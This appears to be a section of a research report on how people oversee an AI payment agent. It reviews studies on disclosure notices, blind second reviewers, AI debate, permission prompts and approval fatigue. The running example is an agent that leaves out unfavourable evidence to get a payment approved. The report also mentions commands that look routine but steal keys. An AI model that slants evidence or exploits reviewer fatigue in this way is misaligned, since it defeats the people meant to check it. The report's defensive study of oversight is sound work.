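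| Correlation between the officers' mistakes | Faulty requests approved, blind reviewer | Faulty requests approved, reviewer who has read the AI's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 48 |
| Highest possible | 30 | 60 |

In the worst case, shown in the last row, the blind reviewer still catches half of the faulty payments that the first officer let through. A reviewer who has read the same case could catch none of them, because the same misleading summary could fool both officers about the same requests. Sharing that summary is also likely to make their mistakes more strongly correlated, so the true gap between the two procedures is probably wider than 18 against 36.

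Forensic laboratories face this problem when a second examiner verifies the first one's result. Dror argues that a verifier who knows the result, and has seen the same biasing information, will tend to repeat the first examiner's errors. In April 2024 an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had confirmed the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known them. Dror also points out that if a DNA analyst knows an eyewitness identified the suspect, the jury counts that identification twice, once from the eyewitness and again through the analyst. Similarly, when two people sign off on a payment after reading the same AI summary, that summary can be counted twice.

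To keep the second reviewer independent, the company has to hide more than the agent's recommendation. The reviewer should work from the supplier's whole folder, rather than the three documents the agent attached, and shouldn't know what the first officer decided. A reviewer who receives only approved requests will know the first officer approved them all, so the company could mix in some that the officer refused and a few old ones it knows to be faulty.

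Dror notes that people are more likely to miss things that are rare, and the first officer has already removed some of the faulty requests. The second reviewer may therefore miss more than the 30% assumed here, unless the company adds enough faulty requests to keep the reviewer alert.

Knowing about the second check may also make the first officer careless. If they approve 80 faulty requests instead of 60, the blind reviewer will miss 24 instead of 18, even if the two officers' errors are uncorrelated. That is still far better than having no second reviewer, but a company that measured only the second reviewer's performance wouldn't notice the first officer's decline.

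### Hearing a second opinion

A second reviewer can stop a payment whatever the first officer thinks, while a second adviser only gives the officer another opinion to weigh. Using an adviser takes fewer resources, but it works only if the officer weighs the two opinions well.

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, compared second opinions with disclosure in an online version of the coin-jar experiment. People looked at small photographs of the jars and received simulated advice, set at the average suggestions from the original experiment. The advice was therefore more exaggerated when the adviser's conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden. Robertson measured errors against what honest advisers thought the jars were worth.

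| Advice | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | $9.76 |
| One biased adviser, conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
| One biased adviser, conflict hidden | $4.85 |
| One unbiased adviser, described as having a conflict | $4.77 |
| One unbiased adviser, nothing said about pay | $4.71 |
| One unbiased adviser, described as paid for accuracy | $3.56 |
| One biased and one unbiased adviser, nothing disclosed | $3.97 |
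| One biased and one unbiased adviser, with disclosure | $2.75 |

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest was associated with larger errors when people had only that biased adviser, but with smaller errors when they also had an unbiased one, apparently because they could then get advice from someone else. When the conflict was disclosed, adding the unbiased adviser cut the average error by more than half.

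Robertson also tried to improve the disclosure by telling people that advisers paid this way suggested $7.68 more on average. They could have subtracted $7.68, and a few did, but others decided the adviser was worthless and ignored the advice. The average error did not fall. The share of people who did at least as well as the typical person with an honest adviser rose from 11% to 21%, though the evidence for that rise is borderline. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to protect its officers by telling them the average size of the agent's bias.

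Disclosure can also worsen judgment when the advice is good. People made errors $1.21 larger when Robertson described an unbiased adviser as having a conflict of interest than when they heard that the same advice came from someone paid for accuracy. Most of a payment agent's recommendations are sound, so a warning on every request will often make approvers doubt good advice.

The benefit of a second opinion seems to be fragile. Cain and colleagues ran a two-adviser study of their own in 2011. People who heard only one adviser with a conflict of interest took the advice more or less at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. People who also heard an adviser without a conflict gave the biased advice less weight. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that this worked only when four conditions held together:

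- people knew that the unbiased advice was unbiased;
- people knew that the biased advice came from someone with a conflict of interest;
- the biased advice was clearly biased;
- people received both pieces of advice at the same time.

Robertson's participants saw both opinions, clearly labeled, before they answered, and the bias was large. Even so, the order mattered. The average error was $3.56 when the unbiased opinion came first and $2.75 when it came last.

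The finance officer's situation would often not meet these conditions. Every sentence in the agent's summary may be accurate, so the bias won't be obvious. A colleague's opinion may arrive the next day, after the officer has decided. The company may also have no good reason to call the second adviser unbiased, particularly if it is another AI from the same developer. These problems favor using a second reviewer who has the power to stop a payment.

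A second opinion can also make the first one worse. In four experiments reported in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available, although Robertson expected that biased advisers might improve if they knew someone would check them. The bias was greater when advisers knew the second opinion was of low quality, and smaller when they knew it was of high quality and easy to get. If an AI agent reacted the same way, a company would do better not to mention a cursory second check in the agent's instructions.

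### One AI adviser or two opposed ones

The company could instead have one AI argue for the payment and another argue against it, and let the officer decide. AI safety researchers call this debate, and they hope that each side will expose the other's errors and omissions. For example, the AI arguing against the payment would have good reason to show the officer the warehouse manager's email.

Recent experiments show that people can be misled whether they hear from a single AI or watch a debate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single AI persuaded nearly half of the investors to give up their own rankings. In Liu and colleagues' debates, a change of style swayed verdicts even though an opponent could respond. These results can't show which arrangement is safer, because the tasks were different and the investors' question had no right answer.

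A fair comparison needs the same kind of question under both arrangements. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) made such a comparison, using human experts in place of AIs. Judges answered difficult questions about a story they could not read, while the experts could read it and quote from it. Judges were correct 74% of the time when they heard one expert, who argued for the right answer half the time, and 84% of the time when they heard two experts argue for opposing answers.

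The judges knew that a lone expert might be arguing for the wrong answer, so they had in effect received a strong fallibility warning. Hearing an opposing expert helped them more than that warning alone. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People who read the debates were correct 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

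In these experiments, one side of every debate was defending the right answer, and a quotation from the story could often show which side that was. But two payment agents can both overlook the same email, especially if they run on the same model and neither opens the file. The lone expert was also wrong half of the time, whereas only 100 of the finance officer's 1,000 requests are faulty. For the other 900, the agent arguing against payment would have to rely on trivial discrepancies, and a persuasive agent could get many sound invoices refused.

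## Limiting what the AI may put in a request

A company can stop the agent from arguing its case instead of adding a second agent to argue against it. The company could let the agent report that the delivery records conflict but not write "approve", or have it fill in a form instead of writing a summary. These limits remove some of the slant before the finance officer reads the request, so the officer has less to correct for. In several experiments, people followed bad advice less often when an AI gave them findings or evidence without a conclusion, but they sometimes made less use of good advice too. Better wording also does little if the officer has stopped reading the requests.

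### A finding or an instruction

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared instructions and flags. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 lay people each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random.

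Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had biased to recommend police help more often when the man was African-American or Muslim. One group received the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Another saw the flag "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag when the model would have recommended medical help. Two more groups saw the same formats from an unbiased model.

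The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1.5 means the odds of calling the police were 50% higher, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Effect on the odds of calling the police | Clinicians, instruction | Clinicians, flag | Lay people, instruction | Lay people, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man was African-American, not white (biased AI) | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Man was Muslim, compared with no religion mentioned (biased AI) | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
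| AI pointed towards the police (biased AI) | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| AI pointed towards the police (unbiased AI) | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

All the effects of instructions were statistically significant. Participants without AI advice showed no significant bias, so the biased instructions seem to have introduced the bias. Clinicians were not clearly better protected than lay people.

The flags prevented this mainly by having little influence. Lay people paid no significant attention to flags from either model. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's, which would be the ideal result. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. But the evidence for a difference between the two models' flags is fairly weak, and the analysis measured bias and agreement with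 the AI, not how often people made the right choice.

With flags, the finance officer would see "warehouse record and delivery note disagree" instead of "refuse". A company that switches to flags should expect its officers to resist a bad agent more, but also to benefit less from a good one.

### A score or a recommendation

A recommendation combines a prediction with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. "There is a 10% chance that this delivery was short" is a prediction. Recommending "Approve" also implies that 10% is low enough, and the company or the officer may disagree.

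Kentucky unintentionally separated risk information from recommendations. Its courts scored defendants from 0 to 24 on factors such as past convictions and missed court dates, and told judges whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, meaning a score of 13 or less. The scoring method stayed the same. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), judges had previously released only 32% of these defendants without money bail.

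Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law recommended nothing. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% in the first group. Some of this rise may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level, although they already seem to have used it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious to judges.

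The recommendation gave judges no new information about these defendants. Albright thinks it changed who would take the blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but no one can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that made it.

A finance officer could use an agent's "approve" as the same kind of excuse without being persuaded by it. Warning the officer that the agent is biased might not help, because the officer could still say "the system recommended it." However, the effect may be smaller for software than for a law. Albright also measured how lenient judges became, not whether they released the right people.

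There is also a good argument for keeping recommendations, because removing them could let more faulty payments through if the agent is much better than the officers at judging payments. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who received both a risk assessment and a recommendation to release or detain. When judges overrode the recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. But the judges also had the risk score, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done worse with the score alone.

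### Evidence or a verdict

The clearest evidence for limiting what an AI may say comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

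The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about 60.5% of these, and unaided people did better. Showing people search results and quotations, but not the AI's verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance.

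Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Wrong verdicts significantly reduced accuracy when shown with reasoning or a confidence level, but not when shown alone. This suggests explaining a wrong answer can make it more harmful.

The researchers had warned raters in several places that the AI's material could mislead them, and described its verdict as a prediction that might be wrong. People still relied on it too much. Every group was warned, so the warnings may have helped somewhat, but removing the verdict clearly reduced the over-reliance that remained.

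By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them significantly with the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An experienced finance officer may resemble these practiced raters more than beginners. Jain and colleagues also found that some fuller kinds of assistance worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, so a company might reasonably withhold verdicts only when the AI is less confident.

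Replacing one verdict with several possible answers does not seem to work as well. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Some saw up to three possible answers from a model, in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence level. On questions that the model got wrong by itself, groups of three people answered correctly 36.7% of the time without the model's suggestions and 20.6% with them.

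In another arrangement, a model split each task into smaller questions for people to answer, but often filled in the answers first. The success rate on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help improved accuracy when the model was right. They also made people better at recognising detailed safe plans but worse at recognising unsafe ones, where accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9%. This looks more like greater willingness to approve than better judgment. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

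For the $48,000 payment, the agent would show evidence by quoting the delivery note and the warehouse manager's email, and would leave the conclusion to the officer. DeepMind's system guaranteed that every quotation appeared on the web page, and a company's software could check an agent's quotations in the same way. This check would prevent invented evidence, but an agent could still quote only the three documents that favour payment, so the company must also control how the agent searches the other thirty-seven.

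### A command or its consequences

Programming agents often ask for permission by showing the command they want to run. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give an example from OpenAI's Codex. A user asked it to replace one word in one file, and the approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked for the file, changed the word and searched for the result. Anyone could have understood the command's effect, which was to change "hello" to "replaced".

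The opposite problem, a harmful command that looks routine, is more dangerous. A short, familiar command to build a program can run a hidden script that copies the user's login keys, and the approval prompt would not show this. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to the misuse in 31. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

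In the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved fewer forbidden requests as the prompt included more facts. Adding only the exact tool, file and recipient reduced approvals from 66 to 52 out of 120. The most elaborate version organised the facts in the full log around one statement, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It did not state that this broke the user's rule.

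Volunteers gave 29 approvals with this version and 39 with the log alone, an advantage that could be due to chance. They decided faster with the statement, taking a median of 33 seconds instead of 39. But when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each version, so one sentence may be too short to explain a complicated history.

The consequence statement also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues based theirs on a separate program that records what the agent does and which files it uses to build others, without relying on the agent's own description. In a test without human reviewers, the program correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to decide. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice a wrong consequence statement, and they might trust it more than a log.

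Another approach is to let the agent act first and show people the result before it becomes permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed a list of them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents that could inspect the effects of their own commands noticed and undid the damage in 8. The changes in the other 3 stayed on hold for the user to reject. These results do not show how well people judge such lists. The method also cannot undo a leaked password or a payment that has reached the supplier's bank. For payments, a company could hold approved ones for a few hours and show the officer what the whole batch would do.

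People can still make bad decisions when a request describes the consequences plainly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The approval prompts described each action in everyday language and made no recommendation. People who had to decide on every action still approved those seven 40.3% of the time.

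Some participants may have liked the extra help, since 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They also had nothing real at stake. Still, about a third approved reading private messages that the task didn't require. The prompts described what the agent would do, but participants had to compare that with the assigned task themselves. Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompts made this comparison easier by repeating the user's instruction.

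### Too many requests to read

None of this helps an officer who clicks "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It would affect the review of a neutral request as much as that of a persuasive one.

In Anthropic's test, hired testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, according to Hyrax, a website that covered the results. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but approve nearly all of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through the rest. People may also reject plans because there is more in them to disagree with, but the contrast suggests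 that one request about a whole task might get more thought than fifty requests about its steps.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the requests they receive. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people do match their attention to the risk when the request makes the risk visible.

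The obvious remedy is for the AI to ask less often, but deciding which requests to drop is hard. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

Letting people set rules in advance did not work well in Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person. But the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who decided on every action, though Yan recruited part of the group separately. When overreach went ahead, it was usually because they had approved it when asked. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan did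 not establish the reason.

More specific options may do better. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual "allow once" and "always allow" with choices such as allowing searches only in the current folder. A request outside that limit triggers a new prompt. In a study, 16 participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones under the usual design, and 15 preferred the new version. On 984 recorded tasks, the software let through 98.3% of harmless actions without asking and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. The recorded tasks did not test whether people chose sensible limits.

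The finance officer could similarly approve "this supplier, up to $2,000 a month, when the order, delivery and invoice match". Software could then pay those invoices without further approval, leaving the officer more time for the $48,000 invoice.

### Free prose or a fixed form

An agent that is barred from making recommendations can still persuade through its prose. In Liu and colleagues' debate experiment, changes in style changed verdicts even though the evidence stayed the same. In Rahman and colleagues' study of investors, the same facts were much more persuasive when they were tied to a person's own circumstances. An agent can't use either technique when it is filling in a form field such as "quantity received".

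That evidence is indirect, because it shows the effect prose can have but not how much of it a form would prevent. Hossain and colleagues' interface is the closest to a tested form, since it always showed the instruction, the pending action and the history in fixed places. The half-completed tasks in Shi and colleagues' study suggest that a form offers little protection if the AI fills it in with its own conclusions. Software should therefore copy as many fields as possible directly from the company's records.

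Here is how the agent's request for $48,000 might look before and after.

| Persuasive request | Neutral request | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Routine payment to a trusted supplier." | "Pay $48,000 to the supplier's usual account. The company cannot recall the money afterwards." | The line now gives the consequence and whether the company can reverse it. |
| "Delivery confirmed, minor discrepancies." | "Ordered: 3 pallets. Driver's note: 3, signed. Warehouse record: 2." | The officer can decide whether a missing third is minor. |
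| "All supporting documents attached." | "3 of 40 documents attached. The other 37 include 1 email about this delivery." | Software counts the documents, so the agent cannot hide the gap. |
| "Prompt payment will protect a valuable relationship." | "Due Friday. Late fee in contract: none found." | A deadline and the known cost of waiting replace a prediction. |
| "Recommendation: approve." | No line | The officer draws the conclusion. |
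| "Approve" preselected, with a reason required only for refusal | "Pay in full", "Pay a different amount" and "Hold and query", with none preselected and a short reason required for each | Refusing takes no more effort than approving, and partial payment becomes an option. |

The new version takes longer to read and answer. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent a median of 16 seconds on a conventional prompt and 33 seconds on one that described the consequences. With the same difference, 1,000 payment requests would take almost five hours longer, which is another reason to use the long form only when the amount of money or the level of doubt justifies it.

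### Whether any request can be neutral

The second version is arguably not neutral either. It puts the missing pallet near the top and mentions the email, and most officers would probably hold the payment after reading it. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI decision support, makes the general point that even systems that only describe a situation do not provide neutral, value-free information. Someone has chosen what these systems measure and what they leave out.

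This is true, but a fixed form has one advantage over an agent's summary, because the agent can't choose the fields to favor one answer. The form shows the warehouse record for every delivery. If all three pallets had arrived, the same line would have read "3, 3, 3" and encouraged the officer to pay. The form's influence therefore depends on the records, whereas an agent could write "minor discrepancies" above either set of figures.

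The more serious objection is that a form can leave out what the officer most needs. Suppose the agent notices that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, a common sign of fraud, but the form has no field for it. Similarly, in a study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, the 10% who improved on the algorithm seemed to do so by using relevant information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight than others on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances.

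The company could add one open field in which the agent must report the strongest fact against payment, with a link to the document, or write "none found". Requiring an answer every time would keep approvers from reading a blank field as a recommendation to approve. The agent could still choose a trivial fact and ignore a serious one, so the field should never replace the records.

The people who choose the fields should also have no stake in the payments. A purchasing team under pressure to pay quickly might drop the warehouse record to save space, and every officer would then miss the same kind of problem. A bad form can do more damage than one bad summary, but an auditor can find the fault by reading a single page.

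## Wording a disclosure and testing the procedure

A company may have good reasons to tell its finance officer what the payment agent did, even if the notice never improves a decision. It can also word the notice to make it easier to act on, and test in an experiment whether officers who see it get better at catching faulty payments.

### Why disclosure may still be owed

Some approvers would decide differently if they knew that no person had read the supplier's documents. An officer might refuse to sign, for example, or sign only for small sums. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that disclosure improves decisions much, but they still consider it desirable in itself because people "deserve accurate information with which to make informed decisions". On this view, a company that conceals the agent's role wrongs the officer even when the payment is sound.

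Disclosure also affects who is held responsible for a bad payment. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines effective human oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" and lists accountability among the things oversight should improve. But a notice can put the blame on the wrong person. This happens if the company displays "AI can make mistakes" and then blames the officer for an email that the agent left out and the officer had no practical way to find. The company should therefore record what the officer saw and could have opened, as well as whether a notice appeared.

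The same record helps auditors trace errors. Suppose they discover in June that one version of the agent skips scanned attachments. If every request since January carries the agent's version number and a list of the files the agent opened, they can find the affected payments in an afternoon. The officer doesn't need these details to approve a payment, so the screen can leave them out. But information the officer does need should not be in a separate database. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website that lists industry payments.

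Disclosure can also deter bias at its source. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, when health and safety disclosures help, it is more often because the organisations they expose change their behaviour than because readers change theirs. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, advisers were about half as likely to accept an avoidable conflict of interest if they had to disclose it. An agent's developer may never see a notice on the officer's screen, so publishing each agent's omission rate to companies choosing between agents would put more pressure on developers.

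### Reducing the pressure to comply

In the first two lottery experiments by Sah and colleagues, people became more likely to take a worse lottery when their adviser disclosed that he or she would gain from it. Four further experiments tested when the pressure to follow the advice weakens. The table covers people whose adviser recommended the worse lottery.

| Experiment | Situation | Took the worse lottery |
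|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adviser disclosed the conflict | 84% |
| 3 | Researchers' note disclosed it | 52% |
| 4 | Adviser disclosed the conflict | 92% |
| 4 | Researchers' note; adviser knew about the note | 72% |
| 4 | Researchers' note; adviser did not know | 47% |
| 5 | Disclosed; chose in front of the adviser | 88% |
| 5 | The same choosers, after the adviser had left | 50% |
| 5 | Disclosed; chose in private from the start | 59% |
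| 5 | Not disclosed; chose in private from the start | 15% |
| 6 | Adviser had inside knowledge and disclosed the conflict | 87% |
| 6 | Adviser had inside knowledge and did not disclose | 64% |

In experiment 3, which had 72 pairs, some choosers learned about the conflict from a note on the back of their instructions just before they met the adviser. They trusted the adviser about as little as choosers who heard it from the adviser directly, but they felt less desire to help the adviser and less discomfort about refusing.

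The note may not have protected people any better than no disclosure would have. Every group in experiments 3 and 4 received a disclosure, but in experiment 1, which used similar prizes, 53% took the worse lottery when nobody disclosed the conflict. A third party's disclosure seems to avoid the extra pressure that an adviser's disclosure creates, which is a smaller benefit than protecting people from bad advice.

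Experiment 4, with 126 pairs, showed that it also matters whether the adviser knows the chooser has received the note. A refusal looks like a judgment about the lotteries if the adviser is unaware of the note, but it can look like unwillingness to help if the adviser knows about it. A purchasing team would soon find out that officers receive a notice about its agent, so the 72% is probably a better guide than the 47%.

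Experiment 5, with 139 pairs, let some choosers reconsider after the adviser had left. With disclosure, 43% of those who had picked the worse lottery switched. Without disclosure, only 28% had picked it in the first place, and none of them switched. Disclosure still had an effect when people chose in private from the start, with 59% taking the worse lottery with disclosure and 15% without it. These people knew that the adviser would learn their choice days later by either receiving a $5 voucher or not, and some may have wanted the adviser to have the voucher. These groups had only about 25 people each, so the percentages are rough.

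Experiment 6 tested whether the pressure persists when the adviser knows more than the chooser. Each lottery included a mystery prize that only the adviser knew. Disclosure still increased compliance. This matters for the finance officer because the agent will often have read more of the folder.

Sah and colleagues conclude that someone other than the adviser should make the disclosure, and that people should decide away from the adviser and have an easy, impersonal way to say no. Sah also recommends disclosing before the advice is given, in clear and prominent wording. For the finance officer, these precautions would mainly reduce pressure from the purchasing manager, not from the agent.

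### A weak disclosure and a better one

Many companies would attach something like this to the $48,000 request, in small grey type below the agent's summary:

> AI-generated content. May contain errors. Please review carefully before approving.

The following version would appear above the summary, and its figures are invented:

> From Finance Control: An AI agent chose the 3 attached documents and wrote the summary. When we tested it on 400 old invoices, it left out evidence against payment 30 times and evidence for payment twice. Before you decide, open the warehouse record and the list of the 37 documents it did not attach. Purchasing will see the decision but not your name. If you approve, we will ask you to confirm tomorrow morning, before the money goes out.

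Most of the changes are untested for AI, or tested only in settings very unlike an approval.

| Change | Reason | Evidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Control issues the notice | In the lottery experiments, people felt less pressure when a third party disclosed the conflict | Untested |
| It describes the agent's work, including the choice of documents | The officer has a reason to suspect an omission | Plain AI labels made no detectable difference; a warning that mentioned selective information roughly halved political persuasion |
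| It gives the direction of the bias | The officer knows which kind of evidence to look for | Mixed, and untested for approvals |
| It gives the size of the bias | The officer does not have to guess | Untested; with human advisers and coin jars, it did not reduce the average error |
| It names the documents to open | Reviewers who learn of a bias may not know what to do about it | Untested as wording, but showing people more facts reduced approvals of forbidden requests |
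| It comes before the summary | Sah recommends disclosure before advice | The order is untested; Ibrahim and colleagues' flattery warnings were visible throughout and did not significantly reduce influence |
| It hides the officer's name from Purchasing and asks for confirmation the next day | In experiment 5, many people changed their minds once the adviser had left | Untested |

Telling people the direction of an AI's bias may do little to protect their judgment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When a chatbot had instructions to promote those titles, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top. In another group, who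 were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each sponsored title, 55.5% still chose one.

The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, although the data are also consistent with a drop of about 12 points. Even a drop that large would have left most of the chatbot's influence in place. Shoppers had little reason to resist the chatbot, since a sponsored book can still be a good one, whereas an officer who pays for a missing pallet has made a mistake. The label also gave shoppers nothing to check, so if the company has room for only one sentence of the better notice, it should probably keep the one that names the documents to open.

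The company can promise to hide the officer's name only from the people who want the payment made, because auditors still have to know who approved what. The request for confirmation should also arrive without the officer having to ask. In experiment 5, the researchers showed choosers the prizes again and invited them to reconsider. An officer with a full queue is unlikely to reopen a finished request unprompted.

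The company could reserve a notice this long for large payments and for requests where its software finds an unattached document about the delivery. It would also have to retest the agent after every update, because the 30 omissions would apply only to the version tested.

### Designing the test

To find out whether any of this protects its officers, the company could randomly assign them to four groups that judge the same set of requests:

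- officers who have the full folder and no AI view;
- officers who also see the agent's summary and recommendation;
- officers who see the same material with the disclosure;
- officers who record a judgment before they see the agent's view.

The group without AI shows how many faults officers would have caught by themselves. In a test on reviews of court documents, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared how many of the AI's wrong recommendations assisted reviewers corrected with how many of the same cases unassisted reviewers got right. The assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse. Without the comparison, their corrections might have looked like proof that the human check was working.

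The test should assign officers, rather than requests, to groups, because an officer who reads the disclosure on Monday will still remember it when reviewing a request without it on Tuesday. A company with too few officers to form groups could switch procedures from month to month, but it would have to use the disclosure last.

The company also needs requests whose correct answer it knows. It can take old invoices that proved sound and make a faulty copy of each, for example by changing the warehouse record. *Beyond Accuracy* used such pairs with AI overseers, who judged 19 tasks in both a correct version and a version with one planted error. The agent should then summarise every altered folder itself, because a summary written by the researchers would test their persuasiveness instead of the agent's. If the agent finds a planted fault and recommends refusal, the company should analyse that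 request separately, since it does not test whether officers can resist bad advice.

Some planted faults should be omissions and others false statements. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to find. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and plain errors at about the same rate, only a quarter to a third of the time. The size of the fault also matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A company that planted only glaring faults would therefore overestimate how well its officers catch smaller ones.

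The test should also include sound requests, because the company could otherwise miss wrongful refusals. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, recommends including statements that are surprising but true. For payments, these could be sound invoices with an odd date or an unfamiliar bank. In *Beyond Accuracy*, AI overseers caught nearly every planted error however the recommendation was presented, but one model's wrongful refusals rose from 58% to 96% as the account of the checks behind the recommendation became more elaborate. Disclosure could similarly lead people to refuse sound requests. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, use the term "disclosure penalty" for the harm disclosure can do when the advice is good.

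Officers should give a reason for each refusal, so that the company can tell whether they found the planted fault or refused by luck. They should know that the company sometimes plants test requests, but not which ones. The payment system must be unable to pay these requests. The test should run for several weeks, because a one-day trial could miss a gradual change in how officers decide. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received bare recommendations needed less evidence to say yes in the second half than in the first, while people without AI did not show this change.

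### Discrimination and threshold in numbers

Once the results are in, the company can calculate whether officers got better at spotting faults or only became stricter. Let H be the share of faulty requests that officers refused and F the share of sound requests that they refused. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the mean of the normal, bell-shaped curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1.

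The formulas treat sound and faulty requests as two overlapping groups, each with its own average level of doubt. The unaided officer refused 10% of sound requests, so the threshold for refusing must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the average doubt that a sound request raises. The officer also refused 70% of faulty requests, so the average for faulty requests must lie 0.52 standard deviations above the threshold. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8 standard deviations. The threshold c is measured from the midpoint between the averages, and a higher c means the officer needs more doubt before refusing.

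The table applies this to the 1,000 invented requests. It also includes an invented result for a judge-first procedure, in which the officer approves 25 faulty requests and refuses 45 sound ones.

| Arrangement | Faulty refused (H) | Sound refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| With the AI's case | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| With the AI's case and a warning | 56% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.75 |
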